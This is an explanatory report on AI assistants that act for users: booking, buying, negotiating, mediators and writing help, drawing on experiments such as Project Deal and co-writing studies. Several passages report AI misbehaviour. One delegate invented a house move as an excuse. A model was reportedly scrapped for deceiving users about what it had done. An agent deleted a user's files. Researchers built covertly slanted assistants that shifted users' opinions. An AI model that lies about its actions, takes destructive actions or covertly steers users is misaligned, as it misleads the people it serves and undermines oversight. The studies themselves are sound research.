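# AI assistants that act for their users: the roles proposed, the personal information they need, and how they can influence choices

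## What does it mean for an AI assistant to act on someone's behalf?

An AI assistant is a computer program that helps a particular person with their own affairs. It is built on a large language model, a system that learns to read and write from huge amounts of text. Early assistants mostly answered questions and drafted text. Many now also act for their users by opening websites, sending emails, filling in forms and making payments. Amazon, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Perplexity, Meta and Microsoft have all built such assistants into browsers and apps since early 2025, according to *Designing Loyalty* (2026), a policy brief from Stanford HAI, an AI institute at Stanford University. An assistant that acts for someone is a kind of representative, like a travel agent, and people have long asked whose interests representatives serve, how much they may decide alone, and how anyone can check.

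### One errand and five parties

Suppose a woman in Chicago asks her assistant to book flights and a hotel for four nights in Lisbon in March, and to spend no more than $1,200. Two products launched in September 2026 handle tasks like this. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) lists booking travel among the tasks of its assistant, Muse. OpenAI says its product, Dots, can make travel arrangements, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*.

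Her request leaves out most of the information the assistant needs. The assistant reads her calendar to find four free nights, and her old bookings to learn that she flies with one bag and avoids early departures. It then searches the booking sites, drops the options that exceed the limit, and ranks the rest by her habits and what she seems willing to pay. It chooses a flight and a hotel, fills in the passenger form, and pays. Muse, for example, can pay through Link, a wallet from the payments company Stripe, which creates a single-use card number so the merchant never sees her real one. She gets a confirmation, and Muse adds the purchase to a log of everything it has done and plans to do.

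Five parties have a stake in how this goes.

| Party | In this errand | What they want |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User, or principal | The traveller | A trip that suits her, at a low price |
| Developer | The company that trained the model | Fees for use of the model, and a good name |
| Deployer | The company that offers her the assistant | Subscriptions, or a share of what she spends |
| Platform | The booking site | Commission, and visitors to its own pages |
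| Counterparty | The airline and the hotel | Full seats and rooms at the best price they can get |

In law and economics, a "principal" is the person whom a representative serves. One company can fill two of these roles, developer and deployer. OpenAI trains the models behind Dots and also offers Dots to the public, and Meta does the same with Muse. A travel company that ran its own assistant on a rented model would be only a deployer.

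A deployer's aims depend a good deal on who pays it. Dots come with a paid ChatGPT subscription. Muse is free for most people, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has said the company plans to fund it by taking a cut of transactions, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), which summarises a report by the newsletter Platformer. He also expects Muse to bring in more revenue per user than Meta's apps do, according to Bell's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* (2026).

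At an invented commission of 3 per cent, the deployer earns $36 on a $1,200 trip and $27 on a $900 one, so it gains $9 if the traveller spends $300 more than she had to. This is a conflict of interest, because the company profits from a choice that is worse for its user. The company may not act on it, since a traveller who finds out may leave, and a cut of sales also rewards the deployer for finishing errands that she would otherwise abandon. Meta says Muse doesn't share conversations with Meta's advertising systems. The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* calls Meta's privacy commitments real but revocable, and points out that Meta earns most of its revenue from knowing what people want.

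Platforms also have their own interests, and some don't want to deal with assistants at all. Resy, a restaurant booking service, has made clear that it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026).

### Who makes the final move

The Lisbon assistant is a delegate, an assistant that takes actions with outside effect, because it makes the booking itself. It would have been an adviser if it had only sent the traveller a shortlist and left the booking to her, and a coach if it had waited for her to choose an itinerary and then warned her that forty minutes is too short to change planes in Madrid.

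*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) sorts AI assistance into three roles according to who starts and who decides, and uses them in a bargaining experiment. An adviser proposes an action and the human decides, a coach criticises what the human proposes, and a delegate decides while the human watches. The scheme draws on a scale from full human control to full machine autonomy, which Sheridan and Verplank proposed in 1978 and Parasuraman and colleagues formalised in 2000. Existing products fit the scheme fairly well. An ordinary chatbot reply is advice, because the user can accept, edit or discard it. Google's Guided Learning and OpenAI's Study Mode are coaches, because they prompt the user to reason first and then comment. ChatGPT Agent is a delegate. One product can also change roles when the user changes a setting. For example, the programming tool Claude Code has a mode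 that only plans, one that asks before each edit, and one that edits automatically.

The distinction between an adviser and a delegate is less clear when the assistant asks for approval before acting. If it fills in a hotel booking form and waits for the traveller to press "approve", she makes the final decision, but the assistant is still a delegate because it performs the booking. If she booked for herself on an adviser's tip, she would go through the hotel site and might notice a cheaper room. When she approves a delegate's booking, she sees the summary it wrote instead.

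### How much it may do alone

Stanford HAI describes a spectrum of autonomy, from systems that pause before each action to systems that run a whole task unsupervised, and stresses that an assistant's place on it is a design choice. For the Lisbon trip, one setting would have the traveller confirm the dates, flight, hotel and payment in turn. Another would let the assistant go ahead with anything refundable under $300 and ask about the rest. At the unsupervised end, the assistant would book the whole trip without asking, and the traveller would find out which hotel it had chosen from the confirmation.

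Muse needs the user's approval for some kinds of action but not others. A separate program called Sentinel checks each action Muse proposes before it reaches the internet, and allows it, blocks it or sends it to the user for approval. Emails and purchases count as sensitive and go to the user, while lower-risk tasks that she has already authorised proceed. Axios reports that she can also grant permission to read and permission to write separately, and limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period of time. The French company Mistral offers more fine-grained approvals in its assistant, Work. Its *Safety and approvals* explains that the user can decline an action, allow it once, or allow that function for the rest of the session.

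Meta's executives told Axios that they decided against requiring approval for every small action because people start approving by reflex. If that is right, a single request at the moment of payment protects the traveller more than the tenth request of the afternoon. Stopping an assistant partway through a task is a poor substitute for approving its actions beforehand. Mistral warns that its stop button is not guaranteed to work, and that users should treat an action as done once it has reached the outside system.

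A delegate's initiative is separate from its authority to act, since it can start tasks that nobody asked for and still need permission to finish them. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot finds that a television its user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. Muse's users can adjust how proactive it is, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop*.

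Users control only some of these settings. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), people give dots goals, define what the dots can do on their own, and can add custom rules. But the deployer decides which settings exist and what their defaults are, and presumably many people never change them.

### The principal–agent problem

What economists call the principal–agent problem can arise when a representative knows things that the principal doesn't and has, or answers to, interests other than the principal's. "Agent" here means any representative, human or otherwise, but AI companies use the same word for a program that acts, so "delegate" is the safer term.

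Most of the trouble arises only when the traveller can't see the options her delegate considered and someone stands to profit from a bad pick. If she could see all four hundred hotels and their prices at a glance, she would spot a bad pick, and it would hardly matter who had hoped to profit from it. If nobody stood to profit, she would have only honest mistakes to fear, even without seeing the list. When both conditions hold, she sees one pleasant hotel at $140 a night, within her budget, and never hears of the equally pleasant one at $105. She could check by searching for herself, but that is the work she delegated, and the more of it she does, the less she gains from delegating.

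Unlike a human travel agent, an AI delegate earns no salary or commission, but the companies that train, configure and run it have interests of their own that can affect how it acts. Stanford HAI warns that developers and deployers may steer agents towards those interests, and that the harm to consumers could stay invisible because nothing currently requires companies to disclose such conflicts. The brief calls for a legal duty of loyalty in response. A dishonest travel agent cheats a few hundred clients, while a single change to a popular assistant's ranking rules reaches all of its users at once.

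The delegate, too, lacks information. The traveller knows what she likes, but the delegate has to infer it, so it works better the more of her calendar, mail and spending records it can read. It also knows her $1,200 limit, which would be useful to any hotel in Lisbon.

### Three ways to fail

Suppose the traveller ends up with a trip for $1,190 when an equally good one was on sale for $900. The receipt would not show which of three failures caused this. The delegate may have misunderstood her, taking "no more than $1,200" as a request for the best trip that $1,200 can buy. It may have understood her but been incompetent, missing the cheaper offer because a page failed to load. Or it may have served someone else, ranking the cheaper trip low because the deployer earns more from the more expensive one.

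The distinction matters because each kind of failure needs a different remedy. A clarifying question addresses misunderstanding, and a more capable, better-tested model addresses much incompetence. Neither helps when the assistant serves someone else, and greater capability could make that failure worse, since a more able assistant is presumably also better at making a poor choice look sensible. *The ethics of advanced AI assistants* (Gabriel and Manzini, 2024) makes part of this distinction by separating accidents that arise from unclear or misread instructions from actions that go against the user's values and interests.

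It can be hard to tell why an agent failed its user. Axios reports that Summer Yue, who works at Meta, posted that an agent called OpenClaw had deleted files from her Mac after she gave it access to her email. The agent may have misread her wishes or carried them out badly. It seems unlikely that it was serving someone else's interests, because it is hard to see who would have profited.

Dishonesty by the model itself is harder to classify. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had scrapped a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done, according to Newsroom America. A model can do this without serving any company. Its deception hides the other failures and so widens the gap in knowledge that makes delegation risky.

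### From software agents to Dots and Muse

Researchers tried the idea in the 1990s, before the technology made it practical, with programs called software agents that sorted a person's email, proposed meeting times or compared prices. Voice assistants such as Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa reached millions of people in the 2010s, but people used them mainly for small commands such as setting a timer. In April 2024 Google DeepMind published a long study, with more than fifty authors, of assistants that could plan and carry out sequences of actions for a user. Gabriel and Manzini, who introduced it, still asked readers to imagine people having assistants book their holidays and manage their social time. They also imagined thousands of assistants trying to book the same service at once and perhaps crashing it, and restaurant booking services now have a similar worry.

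By December 2026 both companies were selling assistants that act for their users. OpenAI launched Dots in September for subscribers on its $100-a-month plan. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that on 2 December it opened them to the $20 plan and to users in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland. Dots can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects. Cheaper models made the wider release possible. By OpenAI's measure, GPT-6.2 Sol costs about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on the more demanding everyday tasks. According to *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026), US subscribers have Wallet, which completes a payment inside ChatGPT with the user's approval, and a new activity view lets people monitor, stop or redirect what their dots are doing.

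Muse has spread faster, no doubt helped by its price. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reported in October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts in its first month and a half. The number of accounts is a poor measure of how many people let Muse spend their money.

Holiday shopping figures suggest that AI assistants rarely buy things for people yet. More than half of Black Friday shoppers used AI to choose what to buy, but AI agents placed only about one order in 6,150, or 0.016 per cent, according to Manic's *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (2026). Muse alone placed 53 per cent of agents' orders in data from the company Forter, as relayed by The Agile Brand Guide's *Yesterday's Marketing Technology & AI News* (2026). According to Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026), AI traffic to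 US retail sites grew 91 per cent in a year, but that figure counts visits, including those by people who follow a chatbot's link and then complete the purchase themselves.

In shopping, at least, AI assistants already commonly act as advisers but still rarely as delegates that make purchases for the user. For now, they influence what people buy mostly through their recommendations. This could change quickly, since Muse was less than three months old on Black Friday and Dots still cost $100 a month.

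Companies and researchers propose a number of roles for assistants, in commerce and in social life:

- buyer
- seller
- negotiator
- writer of messages
- screener of incoming messages
- maker of introductions

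## What can an assistant do for someone who is buying, selling or bargaining?

A delegate handles most purchases in the same steps as the Lisbon trip: it finds out what the user wants, searches, compares and pays. Each step takes more work when the purchase is bigger. For example, a man who wants a used car for less than $9,000 has given only a price and a category, so the delegate asks whether he needs room for two child seats and how far he drives to work. It goes through several hundred listings, checks each car's mileage and history against other records, and drops the cars whose records conflict. It sends the remaining sellers the same questions in one afternoon and ranks the cars by the answers. Finally, it makes an offer and, if he has authorised it, pays the deposit.

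The hardest part of a delegate's job is probably finding out what the user wants. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) give two reasons in *The Coasean Singularity?*, an economics paper on how delegates might change markets: people can't fully state their preferences (nobody could rank the whole Netflix catalogue), and a delegate may misread the preferences they do state. The difficulty grows with the number of things a person cares about. Someone selling a house mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, while a buyer may care about the commute, the schools, the size of the rooms and the resale value, and may not know how she would trade one against another until she sees the house. By this reasoning, people should be willing to let a delegate sell their house well before they let it choose one to buy.

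What a delegate can do also depends on who supplies it. Shahidi and colleagues compare a shop's own delegate to the shoes that a bowling alley lends its customers. The shop's delegate takes no effort to set up and works well in that shop, but it won't search other shops. A delegate that the user brings can compare shops, though a shop may slow it down or refuse to deal with it.

### Selling and haggling

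An assistant acting for a seller writes the listing, sets an asking price, answers questions and chooses among the bidders. It needs to learn less about its user than a buyer's assistant does, but it must know her reservation price, which is the lowest price a seller would accept or the highest a buyer would pay.

An assistant acting as a negotiator can work for the buyer or the seller. It makes offers, responds to the other side's offers, and decides when to walk away. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) describe a buyer who hopes to pay $500 but would go as high as $1,000. His negotiator needs the first figure to choose an opening offer and the second to know when to walk away. If the seller would accept as little as $600, any price between $600 and $1,000 leaves both better off, and they are bargaining over how to divide the $400 difference. A seller who learned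 the buyer's limit could hold out for a price close to $1,000.

Some large firms already automate this work. Walmart, for example, uses automated negotiation with its suppliers, as Erdogan and colleagues note.

### Why delegating could pay

Economists use the term "transaction costs" for the costs of finding out prices, negotiating, writing contracts and checking that the other side keeps to them. Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that these costs largely explain why firms exist, since it can be cheaper to employ someone than to negotiate a new contract for every task. Most of the cost is human time, and Shahidi and colleagues argue that AI delegates could do the same work for very little.

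An assistant that buys, sells or bargains for its user could help in two ways. It may make better decisions than the user would, because it can read every review and every clause of a contract. Or it may decide about as well, or even slightly worse, but save so much effort that the user still benefits. The second benefit could matter more, because it extends to things people currently don't bother to do, such as asking many plumbers for a quote on a dripping tap.

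Standard models of bargaining assume that both sides are impatient, because haggling takes time they would rather spend on something else. An AI delegate uses computing power instead of its user's time, so it can negotiate with many owners of holiday homes at once and start more than a year before the trip. Shahidi and colleagues expect people to adopt delegates first in markets where they already pay human agents or rely on big matching platforms, such as housing, hiring and freelance work. In many of these markets, a novice deals with a professional. A family might buy a house once a decade from people who sell houses every week, and a delegate that draws on millions of past sales could narrow the gap in knowledge.

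The case for delegates weakens once everyone has one. If every renter's delegate opens talks with fifty owners, each owner gets far more enquiries, most of which won't lead to a rental. Something similar has already happened in hiring, where AI makes applications so easy to write that employers struggle to pick out the good candidates. Sellers may also respond by making their prices harder to compare. Price differences between shops have largely survived the internet, which many economists once expected to eliminate them. Shahidi and colleagues, one of whom worked for Amazon when they wrote the paper, leave the overall effect on welfare as an open empirical question.

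### A market run by delegates

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is the fullest test so far of delegates trading real goods for real people. In December 2025 the company recruited 69 of its employees in San Francisco and gave each a budget of $100. Its model Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy, their prices, and how their delegate should behave. One employee asked for a delegate that acted like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and the delegate did so.

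The delegates then traded for a week on Slack, the company's messaging system. Software picked delegates at random to take turns, and on its turn a delegate could post an item, make an offer or close a deal. They had no fixed bargaining procedure and could not consult their users. Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two of them, Claude Opus 4.5, then its frontier model, represented everyone. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real, and participants learned which market it was only after filling in a survey about all four.

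In the real market, the delegates struck 186 deals across more than 500 listed items, worth just over $4,000 in total. People then met and handed over the goods, including a snowboard and a bag of nineteen ping-pong balls. Most of the volunteers said they would do it again, and 46 per cent said they would pay for such a service. The volunteers were employees of the company that makes the delegate, trading with colleagues and spending money they had been given, so the 46 per cent figure is weak evidence of whether other people would pay.

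The mistakes are at least as informative. One delegate bought its user the exact snowboard he already owned. It had evidently worked out his taste, and one question would have prevented the purchase, but the rules gave it no way to ask. Another delegate, while arranging for its user to spend a day with a colleague's dog, apologised for a slow reply and blamed a house move that it had made up. Anthropic suspects that the model was imitating a person chatting online. The outing went ahead and the lie did no harm, but a delegate could also invent facts in a deal over a used car.

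Telling a delegate to bargain hard made no detectable difference. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but their asking prices were also about $26 higher on average. After Anthropic adjusted for asking price, the advantage shrank to around $1 and was not statistically significant. Buyers who asked for aggressive tactics paid no less. The delegates probably didn't ignore the instruction, since they followed others about style, as the cowboy example shows. Perhaps toughness does little when every other delegate is also Claude and will readily deal with someone else. Imas, Lee and Misra found in 2025 that people's instructions do affect how their delegates perform, and Anthropic acknowledges the tension with its own result.

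These results come from a pilot among colleagues who volunteered, in a market that was not designed to be competitive. A company's delegate would have less reason to be pleasant to a stranger. The experiment also had no fifth market in which people haggled for themselves, so we can't tell whether the delegates did better than their users would have.

### What people gain and what they prefer

Zhu and colleagues made that comparison in their bargaining experiment, using chips instead of snowboards. They put 243 people into 81 groups of three. Each player held chips of different colours, and each colour was worth a different, private amount to each player. On each of nine turns, one player proposed a swap, such as seven red chips for three green. The other two privately accepted or declined, and if both accepted, a random draw decided who got the trade.

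Every group played three games, one each with an adviser, a coach and a delegate. The order varied, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash powered all three assistants. Players could use or ignore the help on any turn. If they handed a turn to the delegate, they could read its reasons but couldn't veto its move.

A group's score is its gain as a share of the largest gain possible. Groups without AI averaged 0.537 in an earlier study by Qian and colleagues. People in that study traded cautiously and favoured swaps that looked fair, such as one chip for one chip, even when an uneven swap would have left both sides better off. The table shows how much each form of help changed the score from that baseline, how many players would choose it again, and how often players used it.

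| Form of help | Would choose it again | Change in group score | Used for offers | Used for answers to offers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adviser | 107 | +0.006 | 55% | 29% |
| Coach | 37 | +0.026 | 43% | 27% |
| Delegate | 47 | +0.084 | 49% | 26% |

The other 52 players wanted no help. The most popular form of help had almost no effect on the score. Groups gained most with the delegate, though fewer than one player in five preferred it. Players who liked the adviser often mentioned keeping control.

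Zhu and colleagues think players gained less with the adviser because they had control over the offers. The underlying model tended to propose large, uneven swaps that raised the total gain, and the delegate sent these unchanged. Players with the adviser sent the recommended offer unchanged only 70.6 per cent of the time, and their edits made the trades more like those people make unaided. If that is right, requiring a user's approval could reduce her gains, because she may reject offers that look odd but are good for her. She may also be right to reject such offers when the delegate is less capable than this one or serves someone else, but the experiment included neither case.

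The result is less solid than it looks in the table. If delegates made no difference, a gap as large as 0.084 would still occur by chance about three times in a hundred (p = .034). But testing three forms of help makes a chance finding more likely, and correcting for that raises p to .10, above the usual cut-off of .05. The baseline also comes from a different study with different players. Zhu and colleagues matched the recruitment, pay and game, which helps, but they did not randomly assign people to play with or without AI. Groups of people who used the delegate for only half their offers averaged about 0.62, higher than the 0.595 average in simulated games where the AI made every move. This suggests that luck or a difference between the players accounts for some of the gain.

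Zhu and colleagues found that 51 per cent of the gain went to people who used the delegate to make offers and 49 per cent to people who never did. They explain the non-users' share by the better offers these people received from other people's delegates. On average, the non-users came out slightly ahead of the users. Neither group's improvement is statistically significant after correction. Players also chose whether to use the delegate, so the non-users may have been better at the game. If the pattern is real, people have a reason to let others pay for delegates, since they can benefit from the offers without having one.

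### Bargaining through a neutral mediator

When two delegates talk directly, each has to choose how much to reveal. If a buyer's delegate explains what its user wants, a good deal becomes easier to find, but it also becomes easier for the seller to take most of the benefit.

Erdogan and colleagues tested how delegates' knowledge of traders' values affects the gains from trade, using ten recent models in simulated markets. In one market, three buyers and three sellers each named a price at the same time. Claude Opus 5.5 delegates achieved 94.6 per cent of the possible gains when they knew only how the traders ranked by value or cost. When they knew everyone's exact values, they achieved 64.1 per cent, because sellers asked for more and buyers offered less, leaving many offers below the asking prices. Knowing exact values sometimes helped in a barter game, where it raised Claude Sonnet 5's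 result from 72.1 to 85.6 per cent but lowered GPT-6 Sol's from 97.7 to 90.8 per cent.

Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes one proposed solution, a neutral mediator between the delegates that is run by a trusted third party. Each person talks openly to their own delegate, which also reads their documents and asks about anything it is unsure of. The delegates share private information with the mediator, which keeps it confidential, looks for a deal that both sides would like, and proposes it. Each delegate then takes the proposal to its user and explains the trade-offs, though it checks with the user earlier if something important comes up. In the barter game, Erdogan and colleagues found that a mediator with everyone's exact values came close to the best possible outcome. However, the researchers supplied those values, so nobody had a chance to lie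 about them.

Outside a simulation, people could misstate their values to the mediator, and would sometimes have a reason to. Suppose the mediator promises to arrange a sale whenever the buyer's stated value for a desk is above the seller's, at the price halfway between. The desk is worth $70 to the buyer and $30 to the seller. If both are honest, the buyer pays $50. If he claims that it is worth only $60 to him, he pays $45. But if the seller's figure turns out to be $65, his lie prevents a sale he wanted. On average the buyer still gains from a small lie, because it lowers the price of every sale that goes through and loses only sales that were barely worth making.

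The seller reasons the same way, and when both lie, they can miss a sale that would have benefited them both. Suppose each side thinks the other's value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) sets out Chatterjee and Samuelson's result for what each should do. The seller should state two-thirds of her true value plus $25, and the buyer two-thirds of his plus $8.33. With true values of $30 and $70, they state $45 and $55, and the desk still sells for $50. With true values of $40 and $60, they state about $52 and $48, and there is no sale, although a price of $50 would have left each of them $10 better off. A sale happens only when the desk is worth at least $25 more to the buyer than to the seller, which rules out about 44 per cent of the worthwhile sales. These are the least valuable ones, so the loss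 is about 16 per cent of the total gain.

Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that in this example no rules can produce a larger total gain, as long as both sides are free to stay away and nobody subsidises them. They also proved that, more generally, no voluntary and unsubsidised scheme can secure every worthwhile sale between one buyer and one seller when their possible values overlap and each side's value is uncertain. A mediator can make honesty the best policy, but only by refusing some worthwhile sales. In the desk example, it would have to refuse every sale with a gap of less than $25. An outsider could pay people to be honest, but this would cost about $16.67 per pair, which is as much as the average pair could gain from trading. The loss shrinks as more buyers and sellers join the market.

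A delegate that never lies wouldn't solve this either. A buyer who knows that his delegate will report honestly to the mediator can falsely tell the delegate that his limit is $60, which leaves the delegate misinformed about what he wants too. Forethought accepts that misreporting will sometimes help the user, and aims for a mediator with which lying seldom helps, helps only a little, or helps in circumstances that are hard to recognise. It also says that the security needed for high-stakes negotiations isn't possible today.

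Another way round the problem is to bring in the mediator after the two sides have agreed a price. Howard Raiffa proposed this in 1985 and called it "post-settlement settlement". *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026) tested it with an AI mediator. Pairs of people negotiated the sale of a fictional web address by text chat. In half of the experiment, GPT-4.1 then interviewed each side in private and proposed a revised deal, which replaced the original only if both accepted. A buyer in a hurry hides her deadline while negotiating the price, because the seller could use it to demand more. Once the price is settled, she can reveal the deadline, and the seller may turn out to want a quick sale too.

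Both sides accepted the new proposal in 65 of 75 pairs. The price stayed the same in 73 of the 75, and the mediator added other terms, such as when to pay and who handles the transfer. People who had the mediator rated their satisfaction with the final deal at 5.64 out of 7, against 4.90 for those who didn't. Yang and Nyarko acknowledge that some of this difference may come from the pleasure of a friendly interview and an offer that sounds like a win for everyone, because the comparison group got no interview. They also measured only how people felt about the terms, not whether the terms were worth anything. Still, the results fit the theory well, because the mediator helped with other terms but not with the price, which is what people have most reason to lie about.

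### When the other side has the better delegate

In Project Deal's two mixed markets, people represented by Haiku, the weaker model, did worse than people represented by Opus. Those with Opus completed about two more deals each. For the same item, Opus sold for $2.68 more on average and bought for $2.45 less. Each difference was 12 or 13 per cent of the average price, $20.05. A broken folding bike fetched $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku sold it to the same buyer. Anthropic points out that the price estimates cover only completed sales, so they may overstate the gap if Opus was also better at finding keen buyers and sellers.

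The people who lost out barely seem to have noticed. Twenty-eight participants had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other. When they ranked what they had bought and sold in each, 17 put the Opus market higher and 11 the Haiku market. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. On a seven-point scale where 4 means fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals at 4.05 and Haiku's at 4.06. They could see the results of all four markets when they gave these answers, which no ordinary customer could.

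They may have noticed and not cared. A couple of dollars matters little to someone getting a bicycle they wanted, and 28 people are too few to reveal a mild preference. The same indifference would be more expensive when buying a $9,000 car, where 12 per cent is $1,080, though nobody has shown that the percentage carries over to cars.

In other experiments, the side with the weaker delegate also did worse, but the size of the disadvantage varied. In simulated consumer sales, *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found that buyers with weak models paid roughly 2 per cent more than buyers did when both sides had strong models. The gap may be wider for second-hand goods because they have no going rate. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining between firms in a supply chain, one side agreed to lose money in 22.4 per cent of deals with the weakest group of models, 0.6 per cent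 with the middle group and none with the strongest.

A delegate that accepts a loss and a delegate that faces a better one need different remedies. A modest improvement in the model seems to fix the first problem. The second, which Haiku had in Project Deal, can persist however good the cheaper model becomes, because the other side may still have a better one. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two proposals, a baseline service for everyone and credentials that let a delegate deal only with others of similar ability. The baseline would address the first problem but leave the second largely unsolved. The credentials would address the second directly, but a shop with an excellent delegate has little reason to use a weaker one.

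The advantage that money can buy depends on how much extra computing power improves a delegate's bargaining. If it helps a lot, Shahidi and colleagues expect the price of a delegate to rise with the stakes of the deal, so that the richer side can outspend the poorer one. They also expect the returns to diminish, in which case a cheap delegate would do nearly as well as an expensive one. A person with a mediocre delegate may still be better off than she is now, facing a company's sales staff without help. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) similarly argues that if most consumers had delegates that compared prices and flagged deceptive ones, they could offset some of the advantage that firms would get from theirs.

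Competition won't necessarily improve weak delegates. People normally leave a bad broker once they realise he is bad, but the participants in Project Deal gave little sign of noticing when their delegate was weak. If users can't judge the deals, they will presumably choose a delegate by what they can judge, such as its price, speed and manners. A tester can judge the deals better, because it can run the same sale many times with different delegates and compare the prices they get, much as Anthropic did with its four markets. Shahidi and colleagues expect strong demand for such tests, but also expect users to worry that companies will tune their delegates to score well on them.

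## What can an assistant do in a person's dealings with other people?

An assistant can do anything from finishing a sentence in an email to speaking for a user who isn't present. In a sale, the price gives at least a rough measure of how well the assistant did. There is no similar measure when it apologises to a friend or turns down a dinner invitation, and the friend may care whether the user chose the words.

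### Writing messages in the user's name

Email programs and word processors suggest the next few words as a person types, and chatbots write whole messages from a short instruction. Delegates such as Dots can also send the messages. In dating, people most commonly use AI to draft messages to possible partners and to interpret the replies, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Chatbots Hit The Dating Scene, Becoming The Lovelorn’s Modern-day Cyrano* (2026).

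Someone who types "tell Ana I can't come to her show, and be nice about it" leaves the assistant to choose the tone, the length, the excuse and whether to suggest another evening. The user can change any of this before sending the message, but people seldom change much. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs on political issues. One of three AI models then wrote its own version of each paragraph, and the researchers asked the participants to edit that version until it reflected their opinion. The participants edited only 23 per cent of the AI's paragraphs, mostly lightly. In 63 per cent of cases they preferred the AI's paragraph to their own, and in just over half of those cases they said it expressed their opinion better.

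### How a slanted assistant changes its user's mind

An assistant's suggestions can change what a writer thinks as well as what she writes. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The rest got suggestions from GPT-3, an early language model. Hidden instructions steered these suggestions towards one side. People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that it is good, and a critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction.

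In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of people with the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, against 35 per cent of those who had written alone. Opinions shifted by about a fifth of a standard deviation in both directions, which is usually considered a small effect. Haste explains some of the slant in the posts, since people who finished in under 160 seconds followed the assistant most closely, but those who took four to six minutes also wrote posts that leaned towards the assistant's position.

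*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation, based on interviews with 19 people as they watched replays of their writing sessions and a reanalysis of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. A suggestion appeared after the writer paused for about two seconds, often while they were working out what to say next. Instead of asking themselves what they thought, many writers then asked whether they agreed with the suggestion, which is a much easier test for a sentence to pass. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media, but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong".

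Even rejected suggestions influenced the essays, because some people wrote rebuttals and so stayed on the topic the assistant had raised. They still felt in control because they could delete anything. The assistant supplied about 31 per cent of the average essay, but people who used it finished only about 7.5 per cent sooner.

A weakness of the 2023 experiment was that nobody recorded people's opinions before they wrote. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, including Jakesch and Bhat, recorded opinions beforehand in the second of two newer experiments, which involved 2,582 people in all. Dolan (2026) describes both in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools, some with suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured the tests. On a five-point scale, people who saw suggestions ended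 up nearly half a point more favourable to the tests than people who wrote alone. That is roughly the difference if half of them had moved one step, say from "not sure" to mild agreement.

Another group read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing, and their opinions shifted less, so something about seeing the arguments while writing must add to the effect. About 30 per cent of the people who saw suggestions as they typed accepted none of them, but their opinions shifted too.

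In the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they each wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those who had slanted suggestions from GPT-4 moved towards the side the suggestions favoured, while those who wrote alone did not. Warning some people about the bias beforehand did not reduce the shift, and neither did telling others about it immediately afterwards. About three-quarters of those who had AI help called the suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

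In all three experiments the researchers deliberately built in the slant, so the results show what a slanted assistant can do but don't measure how slanted ordinary assistants are. They also measured opinions soon after the writing, and the shift may fade. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning would work if it appeared beside the suggestions as people write. Mor Naaman, another of the researchers, told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before he turns to AI for help. That fits Bhat and colleagues' finding that suggestions seem to have the most influence on writers who haven't yet formed their own ideas, but these experiments didn't test his habit as a remedy.

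### How recipients judge the sender

AI help also changes what recipients think of the sender. Röttger and colleagues showed the paragraphs from their study to 10,017 readers without mentioning AI. On 100-point scales, readers rated the same writers 7.8 points more confident, 4.5 points friendlier and 4.5 points more extreme in their politics when AI had helped them. Readers also thought they were better educated and richer. Most writers said they would not want AI to make their politics look more extreme, yet they had approved text that did so.

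Writers whose own paragraphs made them seem unconfident gained 18.3 points with AI, while writers who already seemed confident gained 2.6. This helps shy people when they apply for jobs or write to strangers on dating apps. But it also makes it harder for recipients to tell people apart, and if everyone's first message sounds equally confident, they will presumably give first messages less weight.

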